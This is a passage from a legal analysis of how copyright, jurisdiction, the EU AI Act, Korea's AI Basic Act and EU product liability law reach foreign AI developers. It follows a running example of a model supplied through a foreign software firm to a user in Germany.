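- the defendant lives or has its home there
- the defendant carries on business there
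- the defendant committed the wrong there
- someone made a contract connected with the dispute there

The defendant can then rebut the presumption by showing that the connection is too weak to amount to a real relationship between the dispute and the province.

Kimmel found all of these factors except the first. On carrying on business, the judge followed *Equustek*, in which British Columbia courts took jurisdiction over Google because it gathered information there with its crawler and sold services to people in the province, although it had no staff or servers there. OpenAI likewise crawled Canadian websites, and it advertised and sold its services in Ontario. On where the alleged infringement took place, the judge relied on *SOCAN*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision about music on the internet that allows courts to consider the locations of the content provider, host server, intermediaries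 and end user. The contract factor concerned the terms of use on the publishers' websites.

The judge let the claims go ahead against six OpenAI companies and dismissed them against four others. The publishers needed only a good arguable case, while the music publishers in Tennessee had the harder task of producing evidence of what Anthropic did there.

The ruling left open whether the Canadian Copyright Act covers the training. OpenAI can argue later that it does not, and Sookman thinks strong authority supports that argument. *SOCAN* concerned the right to communicate a work to the public. For the right to reproduce a work, Canada's federal courts have held that the only relevant fact is where the new copy takes material form, so copying from a Canadian website onto a server abroad does not infringe. If later courts agree, the publishers will be able to argue in Ontario that Canadian law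 covers training in the United States, but they will lose on that point.

Sookman also criticises the finding about business in Ontario. He writes that the Supreme Court has since required physical presence for that factor, and that Kimmel did not mention those decisions. If physical presence is necessary, a developer that serves a country only through an API escapes this factor, though not necessarily the other two.

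The contract claim may hold up better than the copyright claim because it does not depend on where OpenAI made its copies. If the publishers' terms of use bound OpenAI and prohibited scraping, OpenAI broke them no matter where it stored the text. The hard part is showing that OpenAI agreed to the terms. The publishers rely on a 2011 case in which a court enforced website terms against a commercial scraper, but Sookman doubts that visits by an automated crawler count as acceptance. OpenAI was appealing the jurisdiction ruling in December 2025.

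### A copy inside the model

English copyright law produced a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, even though the defendant was based in London. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability of using millions of its images to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2023 the High Court let the training claim go to trial, although Stability said it had trained the model abroad. Getty abandoned the claim during the trial in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Scaria cited the case in Delhi in support of OpenAI.

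The English court's power over a company based in London was undisputed, but that power did not bring foreign copying under the English statute. In Delhi, by contrast, the judge was willing to apply Indian law to a company that trained its models in America. The locations of a developer's office and its computers can therefore matter separately, and a rule that depends only on the computers lets developers easily choose which law applies.

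Getty's second argument did not require any copying in Britain. The British statute prohibits importing an "infringing copy" in the course of business if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Parliament used this rule to deal with books printed cheaply abroad and shipped to Britain. Getty argued that Stability had imported such an article by making the trained model available for download.

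Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an article can be intangible, so model files could in principle qualify. But she found that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's images and never had, and held that a model of that kind was not an infringing copy. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim, over generated pictures that carried versions of its watermarks. It later obtained permission to appeal on importation.

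A week later the Munich Regional Court took the opposite view of what a model can contain. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, GEMA, the German music rights society, complained that ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. According to ANI's submissions in Delhi, the court found that the model had memorised the lyrics and granted an injunction. AZB & Partners report that Bansal distinguished the case partly because ordinary prompts had produced the lyrics word for word, whereas ANI had used prompts designed to extract its text.

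If a model contains a copy of a work, anyone who downloads the parameters also downloads that copy. A publisher could then point to an infringing copy in its own country if someone there downloaded the model, without asking any court to rule on the original training. Developers that release open weights face the most risk, as they also do under the British rule on importation. With an API, the model stays on the foreign server and the customer receives only its answers, so a local claim would have to concern either those answers or the model on that server.

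### A condition of entry to the EU market

The EU has tried to avoid the question of where the copying took place. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting owners' decisions to reserve their rights. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved their rights, for example through instructions that a crawler can read.

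Recital 106, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, extends this duty to every such developer, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. The stated reason is that a developer should not gain a competitive advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

In form, this sets a condition for selling in Europe, which a developer can avoid by staying out of the market, rather than applying European copyright law to copying in Iowa. It does not make that copying an infringement for which a French novelist could sue in Paris. The objection is that the recital may go further than the Act's articles allow.

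Article 53 does not mention where training takes place. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the actual provisions. Critics can add that Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not apply outside the EU. A developer that trains in Iowa could then comply without doing anything, because EU copyright law would impose no obligations on it there.

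Supporters of the recital can reply that judges may use a preamble to choose between readings that an article's text allows. Many of the largest developers train outside Europe, so the narrow reading would give Article 53 little practical effect. The duty to respect opt-outs is also specific enough to follow anywhere, since a crawler in Iowa can read the same instructions as one in Munich.

The supporters have the better case on opt-outs, where the recital fills a gap in the article without contradicting anything. Their case is weaker if the recital is read as applying the rest of European copyright law, including all its exceptions and national differences, to training done elsewhere. Developers can also accept the duty voluntarily, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did in 2025 by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its copyright chapter commits them to respecting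 machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl the web for training data.

*European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (2016) is a precedent for making market access depend on conduct abroad. Companies had tested cosmetic ingredients on animals outside the EU so that they could sell the products in other countries. The Court of Justice held that EU law could keep those products off the European market if the companies used the test results to show that the products were safe. The Court did not need to decide whether the EU could ban animal testing in another country. However, the marketing ban was in the operative text of the cosmetics regulation, so the case gives less support for imposing such a condition through a recital.

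### A test that nobody ran

The plaintiffs in these copyright cases relied on existing rights. ANI had rights in its articles and GEMA managed rights in lyrics, and the parties disputed how far those rights extend when someone copies the work abroad. When a developer fails to run a safety test, there is no such existing right. The developer in A copied nothing in C, and its omission has no effect in C until someone there is hurt.

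The idea of a chain therefore does not apply to testing before any harm occurs. Bansal's chain began with access to articles from India, whereas a chain of safety decisions usually begins with a meeting at the developer's headquarters. C could point out that the developer trained the model on writing by C's residents, but that connects C with the data and does not show whether the developer tested the model. The worry about evasion does not help C either, because a developer that has always tested its models in California has not moved anything offshore to escape C's law.

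Once the woman is injured, she has a local event to rely on. Her claim is about what the assistant told her in C, and the missing test is relevant as evidence that the developer was careless. Bansal's refusal to separate outputs from training helps her, and the idea was already present in injury law. Under the EU's choice-of-law rules for non-contractual claims, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies, even if the careless act took place elsewhere. For defective products, a company can sometimes avoid the law of the victim's country if it could not reasonably have foreseen that the product, or one of the same type, would be sold there. The court must also take account, as far as appropriate, of the safety rules in force where the company acted.

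So a German court could apply German law to the developer's decision not to test, if it has jurisdiction over the developer. The remedy would normally be money for one patient. The patient would have to persuade the court that a test would have caught the wrong dose, which is difficult when the software firm has changed the model's instructions. The developer might test more thoroughly if it expected many such awards, but no court in C would supervise that testing.

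Contracts can apply to conduct abroad more easily than the copyright statutes can. The Canadian publishers' terms of use might bind OpenAI wherever it stores their articles. A software firm in B could similarly make the developer promise to run certain tests before each release, wherever it does the testing. But few software firms have enough bargaining power to get such a promise from a large developer, and the woman would not be a party to the contract.

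A condition on market access, as in recital 106, can apply without a local copy or a local injury. C's parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in C, and the dispute over the recital shows why it should put the condition in the operative text. But compliance would be harder to check than in copyright. ANI could check its own server logs to see whether a crawler had ignored its instructions, while the evidence that a developer tested its model is in the developer's files in A.

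## How the EU AI Act assigns duties along the chain

The operative articles of the EU AI Act make safety testing a condition of market entry for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer in California or Shanghai has to meet this requirement if its model is on the EU market and the Act treats the developer, rather than another company, as the model's provider. Both conditions can depend on what a software firm further down the chain does.

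Under the Act, a provider develops an AI model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free. A deployer merely uses an AI system in the course of their work. The software firm that builds and sells an assistant is therefore the provider of an AI system, and the developer is the provider of the model inside it. The Act treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

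### Whom the Act covers

Article 2(1), in the copy that Better Regulation publishes, names seven groups:

1. providers anywhere in the world that place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or put a system into service there
2. deployers based in the EU
3. providers and deployers of AI systems that are based outside the EU, if people use the system's output in the EU
4. importers and distributors of AI systems
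5. manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their own product and under their own name
6. authorised representatives, the local agents whom most foreign providers must appoint
7. affected people in the EU

Only the first entry mentions models, so a company that supplies only a model can come under the Act only through that entry, and where it trains the model or keeps its servers makes no difference. Under the second entry, a clinic in Munich that uses an assistant is a deployer even if every computer involved is in Oregon. The fourth entry matters if the software firm sells through a European reseller. The reseller has its own duties if the system is high-risk, a category that covers uses such as credit scoring and some medical devices.

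The third entry, the output rule, covers work done abroad. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, give the example of a credit score that a company generates in Lagos and a European lender relies on. Nobody has sold the scoring system in Europe, but the company may still come under the Act. Otherwise European lenders could escape the rules by buying scores from abroad.

Recital 22 in the Act's preamble says that the Act should cover foreign providers and deployers to the extent that the output "is intended to be used in the Union", whereas the article requires only that it "is used" there. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) considers the difference slight but material. Suppose a consultancy in Brazil uses an AI system to write a report for a Brazilian client, who later forwards it to an office in Berlin. The consultancy is covered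 under the article's wording but not under the recital's. The output rule is a targeting test if read with the recital, but on its own it resembles Korea's effects clause, because the article does not require the use in Europe to be substantial or foreseeable.

The case for following the recital is weaker here than it was for copyright, because this article addresses the point. However, a literal reading would cover almost any business in the world whose AI-written documents end up in Europe. The recital also gives the rule's purpose as preventing circumvention, which suggests that the rule covers only output somebody intended for Europe. A court would probably look for some such limit. Okoro and Radeljić still count the meaning of "used" among the Act's open questions.

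The output rule applies to AI systems, which leaves a gap for model developers. Suppose the software firm never sells its assistant in Germany, but its staff in B use it to answer questions from German clinics and email the answers. The firm comes under the Act because the clinics use the output. The output rule does not cover the developer in A, because it sold access to a model, not a system, to a customer outside the EU. If the developer had supplied the firm with a finished chatbot, it would be the provider of a system, and the rule would cover it.

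It can be hard to tell whether a developer is selling a model or a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the Act's definitions leave it uncertain where a system begins and who bears a provider's duties in complex arrangements. An API that adds safety filters, standing instructions and web search to every request looks less like a bare model than the parameters alone would. Even a developer covered by the output rule may have few duties, because the heavy duties for systems fall on high-risk ones. A medical device that needs approval from an independent certifier is high-risk, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, but an assistant that only chats about medicines may not be.

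### When a model is on the market

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the first entry applies to models. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

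As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, however much computing its developer used.

The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. By the Commission's reading, a developer does this when it first offers the model there through an API, a cloud service or a public download page, copies it onto a customer's own computers, or builds it into a chatbot or mobile app. Some uses inside the developer's own business also count. A developer can place a model on the market without handing over a copy, so API access does not cause the difficulty here that it caused for the copyright plaintiffs.

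A developer that uploads its model to an online repository is the model's provider, and hosting the model does not make the repository its provider. If a company commissions a model from another company and markets it, the commissioning company is the provider.

Only the first supply of a model in the EU counts as placing it on the market. A developer that already sells its own chatbot in Germany has therefore placed the underlying model on the market, and later sales through foreign firms do not change that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already placed their main models on the EU market in this way. Supply through intermediaries matters for developers that do not supply the EU market themselves, or that keep a particular model out of it.

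### The chain from A to B to Germany

If the developer in A sells API access to a software firm in France, the model is immediately on the EU market. The developer is the provider of the model, and the firm is the provider of the assistant.

The running example is a harder case. The woman is in Germany and the software firm is in B, outside the EU. The developer has sold access only in B, but the firm builds the assistant and launches it in Germany. According to the guidelines, the model is then on the EU market because a system containing it is, and the developer is its provider. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, give the software firm the information it needs, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also assess and reduce its risks.

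The model's arrival on the market is enough for the Act to apply, even if the developer did not target Germany or know that the firm would sell there, and even if the model harms no one. The rule therefore differs from both a targeting test and a pure effects test.

The guidelines go further here than the text of the Act clearly does. Article 2(1) covers providers "placing on the market" a model, and the developer in A has not itself offered anything in Europe. Under Recital 97, the rules for models also apply when a model is part of a system, but the recital's example is a developer that builds its own model into its own system. A developer could argue before the Court of Justice that another company's decision to sell in Germany cannot make the developer a European provider.

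The Commission's reason is that every general-purpose model in use in the EU should comply. It could also argue that developers might otherwise avoid the Act by selling through a foreign firm. The argument is stronger for an API, which the developer can cut off, than for open weights.

Under the guidelines, the developer can avoid this result if its terms exclude distribution and use of the model on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its integration into systems meant for the EU. If the developer's contract contains such a ban and the software firm launches in Germany anyway, the firm is the provider of the model as well as the assistant, and the developer has no duties under the rules for models. The developer can sue the firm for breach of contract or cut off its access, but the guidelines do not require either.

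An exclusion protects the developer less against the injured woman's claim. She could still bring it, because the guidelines interpret only the AI Act and expressly do not apply to liability law. The exclusion might still help the developer avoid German product liability law, since it makes the sale in Germany harder to foresee.

### Keeping a model out of Europe

Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, contains the best-known regional restriction in an open-weight licence. The licence grants no rights to individuals who live in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models.

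Meta's restriction depends on who the licensee is rather than where the model goes, which is what matters under the Commission's guidelines. A company in B can take the licence, build Llama 4 into an assistant and sell it to Germans without breaching the terms. The restriction is therefore hard to describe as a clear exclusion of use on the EU market. Meta would probably be the provider as soon as such a product reached the EU, even though no German company could have obtained the licence to build it.

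Developers can also keep a product out of the EU, as OpenAI did with its video generator Sora for about two months after its December 2024 launch. This avoids the Act's duties for model providers only if the model itself also stays off the EU market. Anthropic was selling API access in Europe before it opened its Claude chatbot to Europeans in May 2024, and under the present rules the first API sale would have put the model on that market.

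Resellers are the weak point of any exclusion, because a software firm that buys through one may launch in Germany without hearing of the ban. Users already get around the geographical limits that developers impose elsewhere. After OpenAI began blocking API traffic from mainland China in July 2024, users there kept reaching its models through proxies and intermediaries.

The guidelines do not specify whether an exclusion has to be effective. The test is whether the developer clearly excluded the EU, which suggests that a single breach would not invalidate a well-drafted ban. A developer that could see German users in its logs, did nothing and kept collecting fees would have a much weaker case, since its conduct would contradict its terms. An API developer can close the accounts of customers who break the ban, which a developer of open weights cannot do.

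A developer that excludes Europe also gives up the Act's concessions to open-source models. Providers of such models do not have to write the technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model or appoint an authorised representative, though they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the developer publishes the parameters and does not charge for access. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions, but not licences that restrict the model to non-commercial use or set extra conditions for products with very many users. A ban on a whole region is not a proportionate safety restriction. If a court found a developer's exclusion too vague to count, the developer would be the provider and would probably also have lost the open-source exemption.

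### How much fine-tuning makes a new provider

Software firms often change a model before they sell it. The Commission considers that a firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the firm used more than a third as much computing to modify the model as went into training the original.

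If a developer trains a model with 3×10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a firm that modifies it is a third of that, or 10²⁵. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 10²³ operations uses a hundredth of the threshold, so it does not become the provider of a model, but it is still the provider of the assistant it builds.

Developers seldom publish these figures. If the firm cannot be expected to know or estimate the original amount, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for all others. The same fine-tuning run of 10²³ operations then has different results:

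| Computing used to train the original | Threshold for the firm | Does the firm become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | No |
| Unknown, model has systemic risk | about 3.3×10²⁴ | No |
| 3×10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | No |
| Unknown, model has no systemic risk | about 3.3×10²² | Yes |
| 2×10²³ | about 6.7×10²² | Yes |

A firm that fine-tunes a mid-sized model without knowing how much computing was used to train it can therefore become a provider, while a competitor that knows the figure and makes the same change would not. This gives firms a reason to ask the developer for the figure.

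Fine-tuning through an API makes it harder to decide who modified the model. The customer supplies examples, but the training usually runs on the developer's servers and the developer keeps the resulting parameters. A footnote in the guidelines says that control of the parameters may be an important factor in this decision. If so, an API customer may not count as the modifier even after a very large training run, and the changes would be treated as part of the developer's own model.

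Computing power is also a poor guide to danger. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a short fine-tuning run, using far less than a third of the original model's training compute, can remove a model's refusals to help with harmful requests. The guidelines call the threshold an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could depart from it where a small change creates a large risk. But the Commission's online summary says that companies become providers specifically when they exceed a third, and a firm that relied on this would have reason to complain if it were treated as a provider below that level. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may reach the threshold at present.

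### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act's safety duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the products that contain them. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The deadline can fall before training ends, since companies reserve the computing in advance.

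A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as models improve. It cannot do so by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The open-source exemptions do not apply to a model with systemic risk.

The model in the fine-tuning example is above the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer in A has the safety duties once the assistant is on sale in Germany, unless the developer excluded the EU. If a firm modified such a model using more than a third of the computing used to train the original, the modified model would also count as a model with systemic risk, and the firm would have the safety duties for it.

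Some dangerous models fall outside the systemic-risk category. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the concern that releasing models like ESM3, which generates proteins, could make biological weapons easier to develop. It finds no apparent way to bring ESM3 under the systemic-risk rules, because the Act's wording is ambiguous and the guidelines interpret it narrowly. In that case, the EU cannot use those rules to require the developer to limit who can use the model, even if the developer sells it openly in Europe.

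### Staying within the letter of the Act

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe how companies might comply with the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. They found little evidence of companies doing this yet, so they argue largely from other industries. The incentive is to avoid the cost of compliance, and they cite estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and models.

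Several of their strategies concern the output rule. A company could keep its AI system outside the EU and pass the results to a person there, who makes the decision that reaches Europe. It could then argue that Europeans are using a human decision, not the output of an AI system. Conventional software can take the person's place. In one example, AI models abroad label the speech, images and sound in a video, and an ordinary program combines the labels into a single tag, which is all that users in the EU receive.

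Both arguments have some chance, because the Act does not specify how much a person or program must add before the output stops being the system's. But they look weak when the addition is only a formality. If an analyst in Lagos signs off on every credit score the system produces, the European lender is still using the system's score. Recital 22 says the rule is meant to prevent circumvention, which would count against the company.

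Yew and colleagues also suggest that a deployer could move its servers out of the EU. That alone should not affect whether the Act applies, since under Article 2(1) that depends on where the deployer is based. Their argument is stronger for the copyright duty, where the place of training may still matter.

Companies could also exploit the Act's exemptions and thresholds. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and a company could label commercial work as research. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. A developer might also stay below 10²⁵ operations by distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the guidelines, which the Commission issued a month after the paper appeared, the developer need not count the computing that trained the larger model, but it must count the computing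 that generated the training examples unless they are publicly accessible.

Companies could also shift the role of provider to someone else. The Act makes a firm the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. Yew and colleagues point out that this gives the original provider a reason to describe its product's intended uses as narrowly as possible. Downstream firms have an incentive to steer a system with written instructions rather than fine-tuning, so that nobody can say they substantially modified it. Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to make clear that the Act still covers systems with a human or software layer on top, and to consider requiring independent risk assessments.

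### Duties that need the developer's knowledge

A firm that ignores an exclusion and launches in Germany takes on duties it can hardly perform. It must document how another company trained and tested the model and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. If the model has systemic risk, the firm must also evaluate it, track serious incidents and protect the computers that run it. An API customer can test the model's answers but cannot inspect the training records or secure the developer's data centre.

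A firm that modifies a model enough to cross the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. The guidelines do not narrow these duties for a firm that brings an excluded model to Europe without changing it.

The exclusion is therefore, in practice, a ban on bringing the model to Europe. This is defensible, since the firm broke its contract and someone should answer for every model on the market, but it is harsher on a firm whose reseller never passed on the ban. It also has a drawback for safety, because if the assistant is already on sale, the AI Office can pursue a company that lacks the information, while the developer, which has it, is not the provider.

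The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It did not change the output rule, the 10²⁵ presumption, the duties of model providers or the first entry of Article 2(1). But it strengthened two rules in Article 25 on sharing information along the chain, which apply only to high-risk systems.

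The first duty requires a provider to cooperate with a firm that turns the provider's system into a high-risk one, for example by making a general chatbot into a medical device. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a partial answer to the need for coordination along the chain. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies what the original provider must supply, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so, as with regional exclusion, a developer can use its own terms to limit its responsibility.

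The second rule has no such opt-out. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies an AI model for it must have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. If the software firm sells its assistant in Germany as a high-risk medical device, the developer would have to sign one. The rule exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so a developer of open weights may need an agreement with every European device maker that downloads them. The licence could perhaps serve as that agreement.

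The amendment introduces fines for breaching either rule. It also postpones both rules, along with the other high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. It is doubtful whether the two rules could bind a developer that excluded the EU, because Article 2(1) does not list suppliers of components and the developer would not be a provider on the EU market.

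Until then, and for systems that are not high-risk, companies have to settle most of this among themselves. Developers pass duties down the chain through their acceptable-use policies, which the Act requires them to include in the documentation for firms that build on their models. European customers also pass duties up to their suppliers. Okoro and Radeljić list the forms this takes for suppliers in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, including procurement questionnaires, warranties, audit clauses and promises to report incidents or cover losses.

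The supplier in the middle may be unable to keep such promises. A company in Nairobi that builds on a foreign model can assure a European bank that it has tested its own product, but it may not be able to say how the developer tested the model, because vendors can withhold this on grounds of security or intellectual property. Okoro and Radeljić also stress that a contract does not make anyone subject to the Act. If the developer in A breaks a promise to test its model, the software firm can sue for damages, but the AI Office cannot enforce the promise.

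## Laws that make a local party answer for a foreign developer

A contract between two companies is little use to a regulator or a patient who has no one nearby to hold responsible. Some laws therefore place duties on a local person or business. The EU and South Korea make foreign developers appoint a local representative. The EU's new product liability rules let an injured person claim against several businesses in the supply chain, including some that only passed the product on. China regulates public-facing apps and expects them to run on models the authorities have already reviewed.

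### Representatives in the EU and South Korea

Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires the mandate to cover four tasks:

- checking that the developer has written the technical documentation and met its other duties, including the safety duties if the model has systemic risk
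- keeping a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market
- giving the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information that shows whether the developer complies
- cooperating with the authorities in any action over the model, including when it is part of someone else's system

The authorities can deal with the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Keeping the model on the market without a representative is itself a breach. But the representative checks paperwork and does not test the model, so it can report only what the developer shows it. It also risks little under the Act if it asks few questions, because the Commission can fine only the providers of general-purpose models over those models.

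The Act exempts open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, so the regulator has no local contact for some of the models that are hardest to withdraw.

Article 54 also fits the running example badly. On the Commission's reading, the model reaches the EU market when the software firm in B launches its assistant in Germany, so the developer in A should have appointed a representative before then, even if it did not know about the launch. A developer that sells API access to any business can be sure of complying only if it appoints a representative in advance or clearly excludes the EU in its terms.

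South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects Koreans, and the representative gives the science ministry someone in the country to deal with. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, explains that a company with no address or office in Korea must appoint one if it meets any of these conditions:

1. total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $750 million) in the previous year
2. revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) in the previous year
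3. an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of that year
4. an earlier fine for disobeying an order from the ministry to suspend or correct something

The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, published an analysis criticizing the thresholds for exempting all but the largest technology companies. That seems wrong about the second threshold, since many start-ups earn $7.5 million a year from AI services and the threshold appears to include sales outside Korea. The user threshold is harder to apply to API sales, because a developer often cannot count the people who use its customers' products.

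The Korean representative submits the results of the developer's safety measures for the largest models and can ask the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact". The representative also helps with the duties for high-impact systems, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the Act while doing this work, the law treats the breach as the developer's own.

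South Korea's fine for failing to appoint a local representative is 20 million won (about $15,000) for the first violation and for each later one. The ministry's grace period covers fines and most investigations, except after serious harm such as a death, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Officials told Seulgi Son, a reporter at DigitalToday, that companies worry less about the penalty than about how complying with Korean law would affect their contracts and their position under international law.

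### Who has appointed a representative

By 7 August 2026 Anthropic was the only foreign company to have both appointed a representative under the AI Basic Act and reported it, according to ZDNet Korea. Google had applied and was adding to its paperwork. Neither OpenAI nor any Chinese developer had completed the process. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to ask what was delaying them. Some in the industry thought that companies already in regular talks with the ministry saw no urgency, and that others were waiting to see whether parliament would change the rules.

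Chinese companies do have Korean representatives under other laws. AliExpress, Temu and the carmaker BYD have appointed their Korean subsidiaries under the privacy law. A new e-commerce rule will require large foreign platforms to name a representative by 21 January 2027, and *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) lists Alibaba and OpenAI among the companies covered. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, but its representative under this rule will handle consumer disputes and legal notices about online sales, which have little to do with model testing.

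It is harder to tell who has complied with Article 54, because the AI Act does not create a public register of these representatives.

Anthropic chose its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea, as its representative and named a legal executive at its headquarters to act for it, Son reports. Korean lawmakers prefer subsidiaries in this role. The privacy law now requires a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary, after regulators found 16 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, using law firms or other outside entities. A bill introduced in May 2026 would also favour subsidiaries under the AI Basic Act. A subsidiary can get answers from headquarters and may have money in the country. But Article 54 of the EU AI Act relies on the representative being willing to resign and report the developer, and a subsidiary is unlikely to do that to its parent. An outside law firm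 could resign more easily, though it would probably know less.

### Product liability in the EU

A representative deals with regulators, but the woman in hospital wants compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on defective products. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she need not prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

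Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market from that date. A correction in May 2026 fixed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive. An assistant launched earlier stays under the old rules unless an update changes it substantially, in which case it counts as newly launched.

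The new directive expressly covers software, and according to its preamble it makes no difference whether the software is on the user's device or in the cloud. But information is not a product, and a defendant could argue that bad information, not the software, put the woman in hospital. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes.

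She can reply that a newspaper only carries its columns, whereas the assistant's software produces its answers. The preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers and keeps a manufacturer liable when a product designed to be able to behave unexpectedly causes harm. Her argument is the better one, but it is untested.

If the assistant is a defective product, she can go down a list of possible defendants. In the example, both the software firm and the developer are outside the EU.

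| Party | When it is liable | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product was defective | The software firm in B |
| Component maker | Its component made the product defective | The developer in A, if the model was at fault |
| Importer | The manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU | A European business, if one was the first to supply the assistant or model there |
| Authorised representative | The manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU | Whoever represents the firm or the developer |
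| Fulfilment service | There is no importer or representative in the EU | Nobody, because software needs no storing, packing or posting |
| Distributor | It cannot name a liable party in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month | A European reseller, if there was one |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, if it appears to be the seller or to control the seller | Possibly the app store |

### Whether an API model is a component

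The developer's place on the list depends on whether a model that stays on the developer's servers is a component of the assistant. The directive defines a component as any item, tangible or not, that is integrated into a product or interconnected with it. This includes a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. An assistant cannot answer without its model, so a model reached by API seems to qualify. The preamble gives similar examples, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.

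The connection must also have been within the control of the product's manufacturer. The software firm easily meets this condition because it wrote the code that calls the API. The preamble excludes internet access because manufacturers do not control it.

The developer still has a defence, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the EU market. The developer sold access only in B, and it can argue that the software firm alone brought anything to Germany. The Commission's broader view of when a model reaches the market concerns the AI Act and does not apply here. However, the directive expressly provides for component makers outside the EU, and the developer's own servers generate the answers the woman receives in Germany, which looks like supplying something for use there. The developer would have a stronger case if it had handed over a copy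 of the model in B.

A component maker is also not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. That would protect the developer if the software firm had told the assistant to recommend doses. But the developer cannot use the usual defence that the defect arose after launch if its own update, or its failure to supply a necessary safety update, caused the defect.

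The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity. If a business builds an AI model supplied this way into its product, the business is liable for the model's defects and the developer is not.

### The nearest defendant

If the software firm were French, the woman could claim against it in Europe, so she would hardly need the rest of the list. Because the firm is in B, her nearest defendant may be the developer's representative under the AI Act. The directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate to act for it in specified tasks. Article 54 of the AI Act requires such a mandate, and the directive's preamble refers to representatives appointed under EU legislation, with product safety law only as an example.

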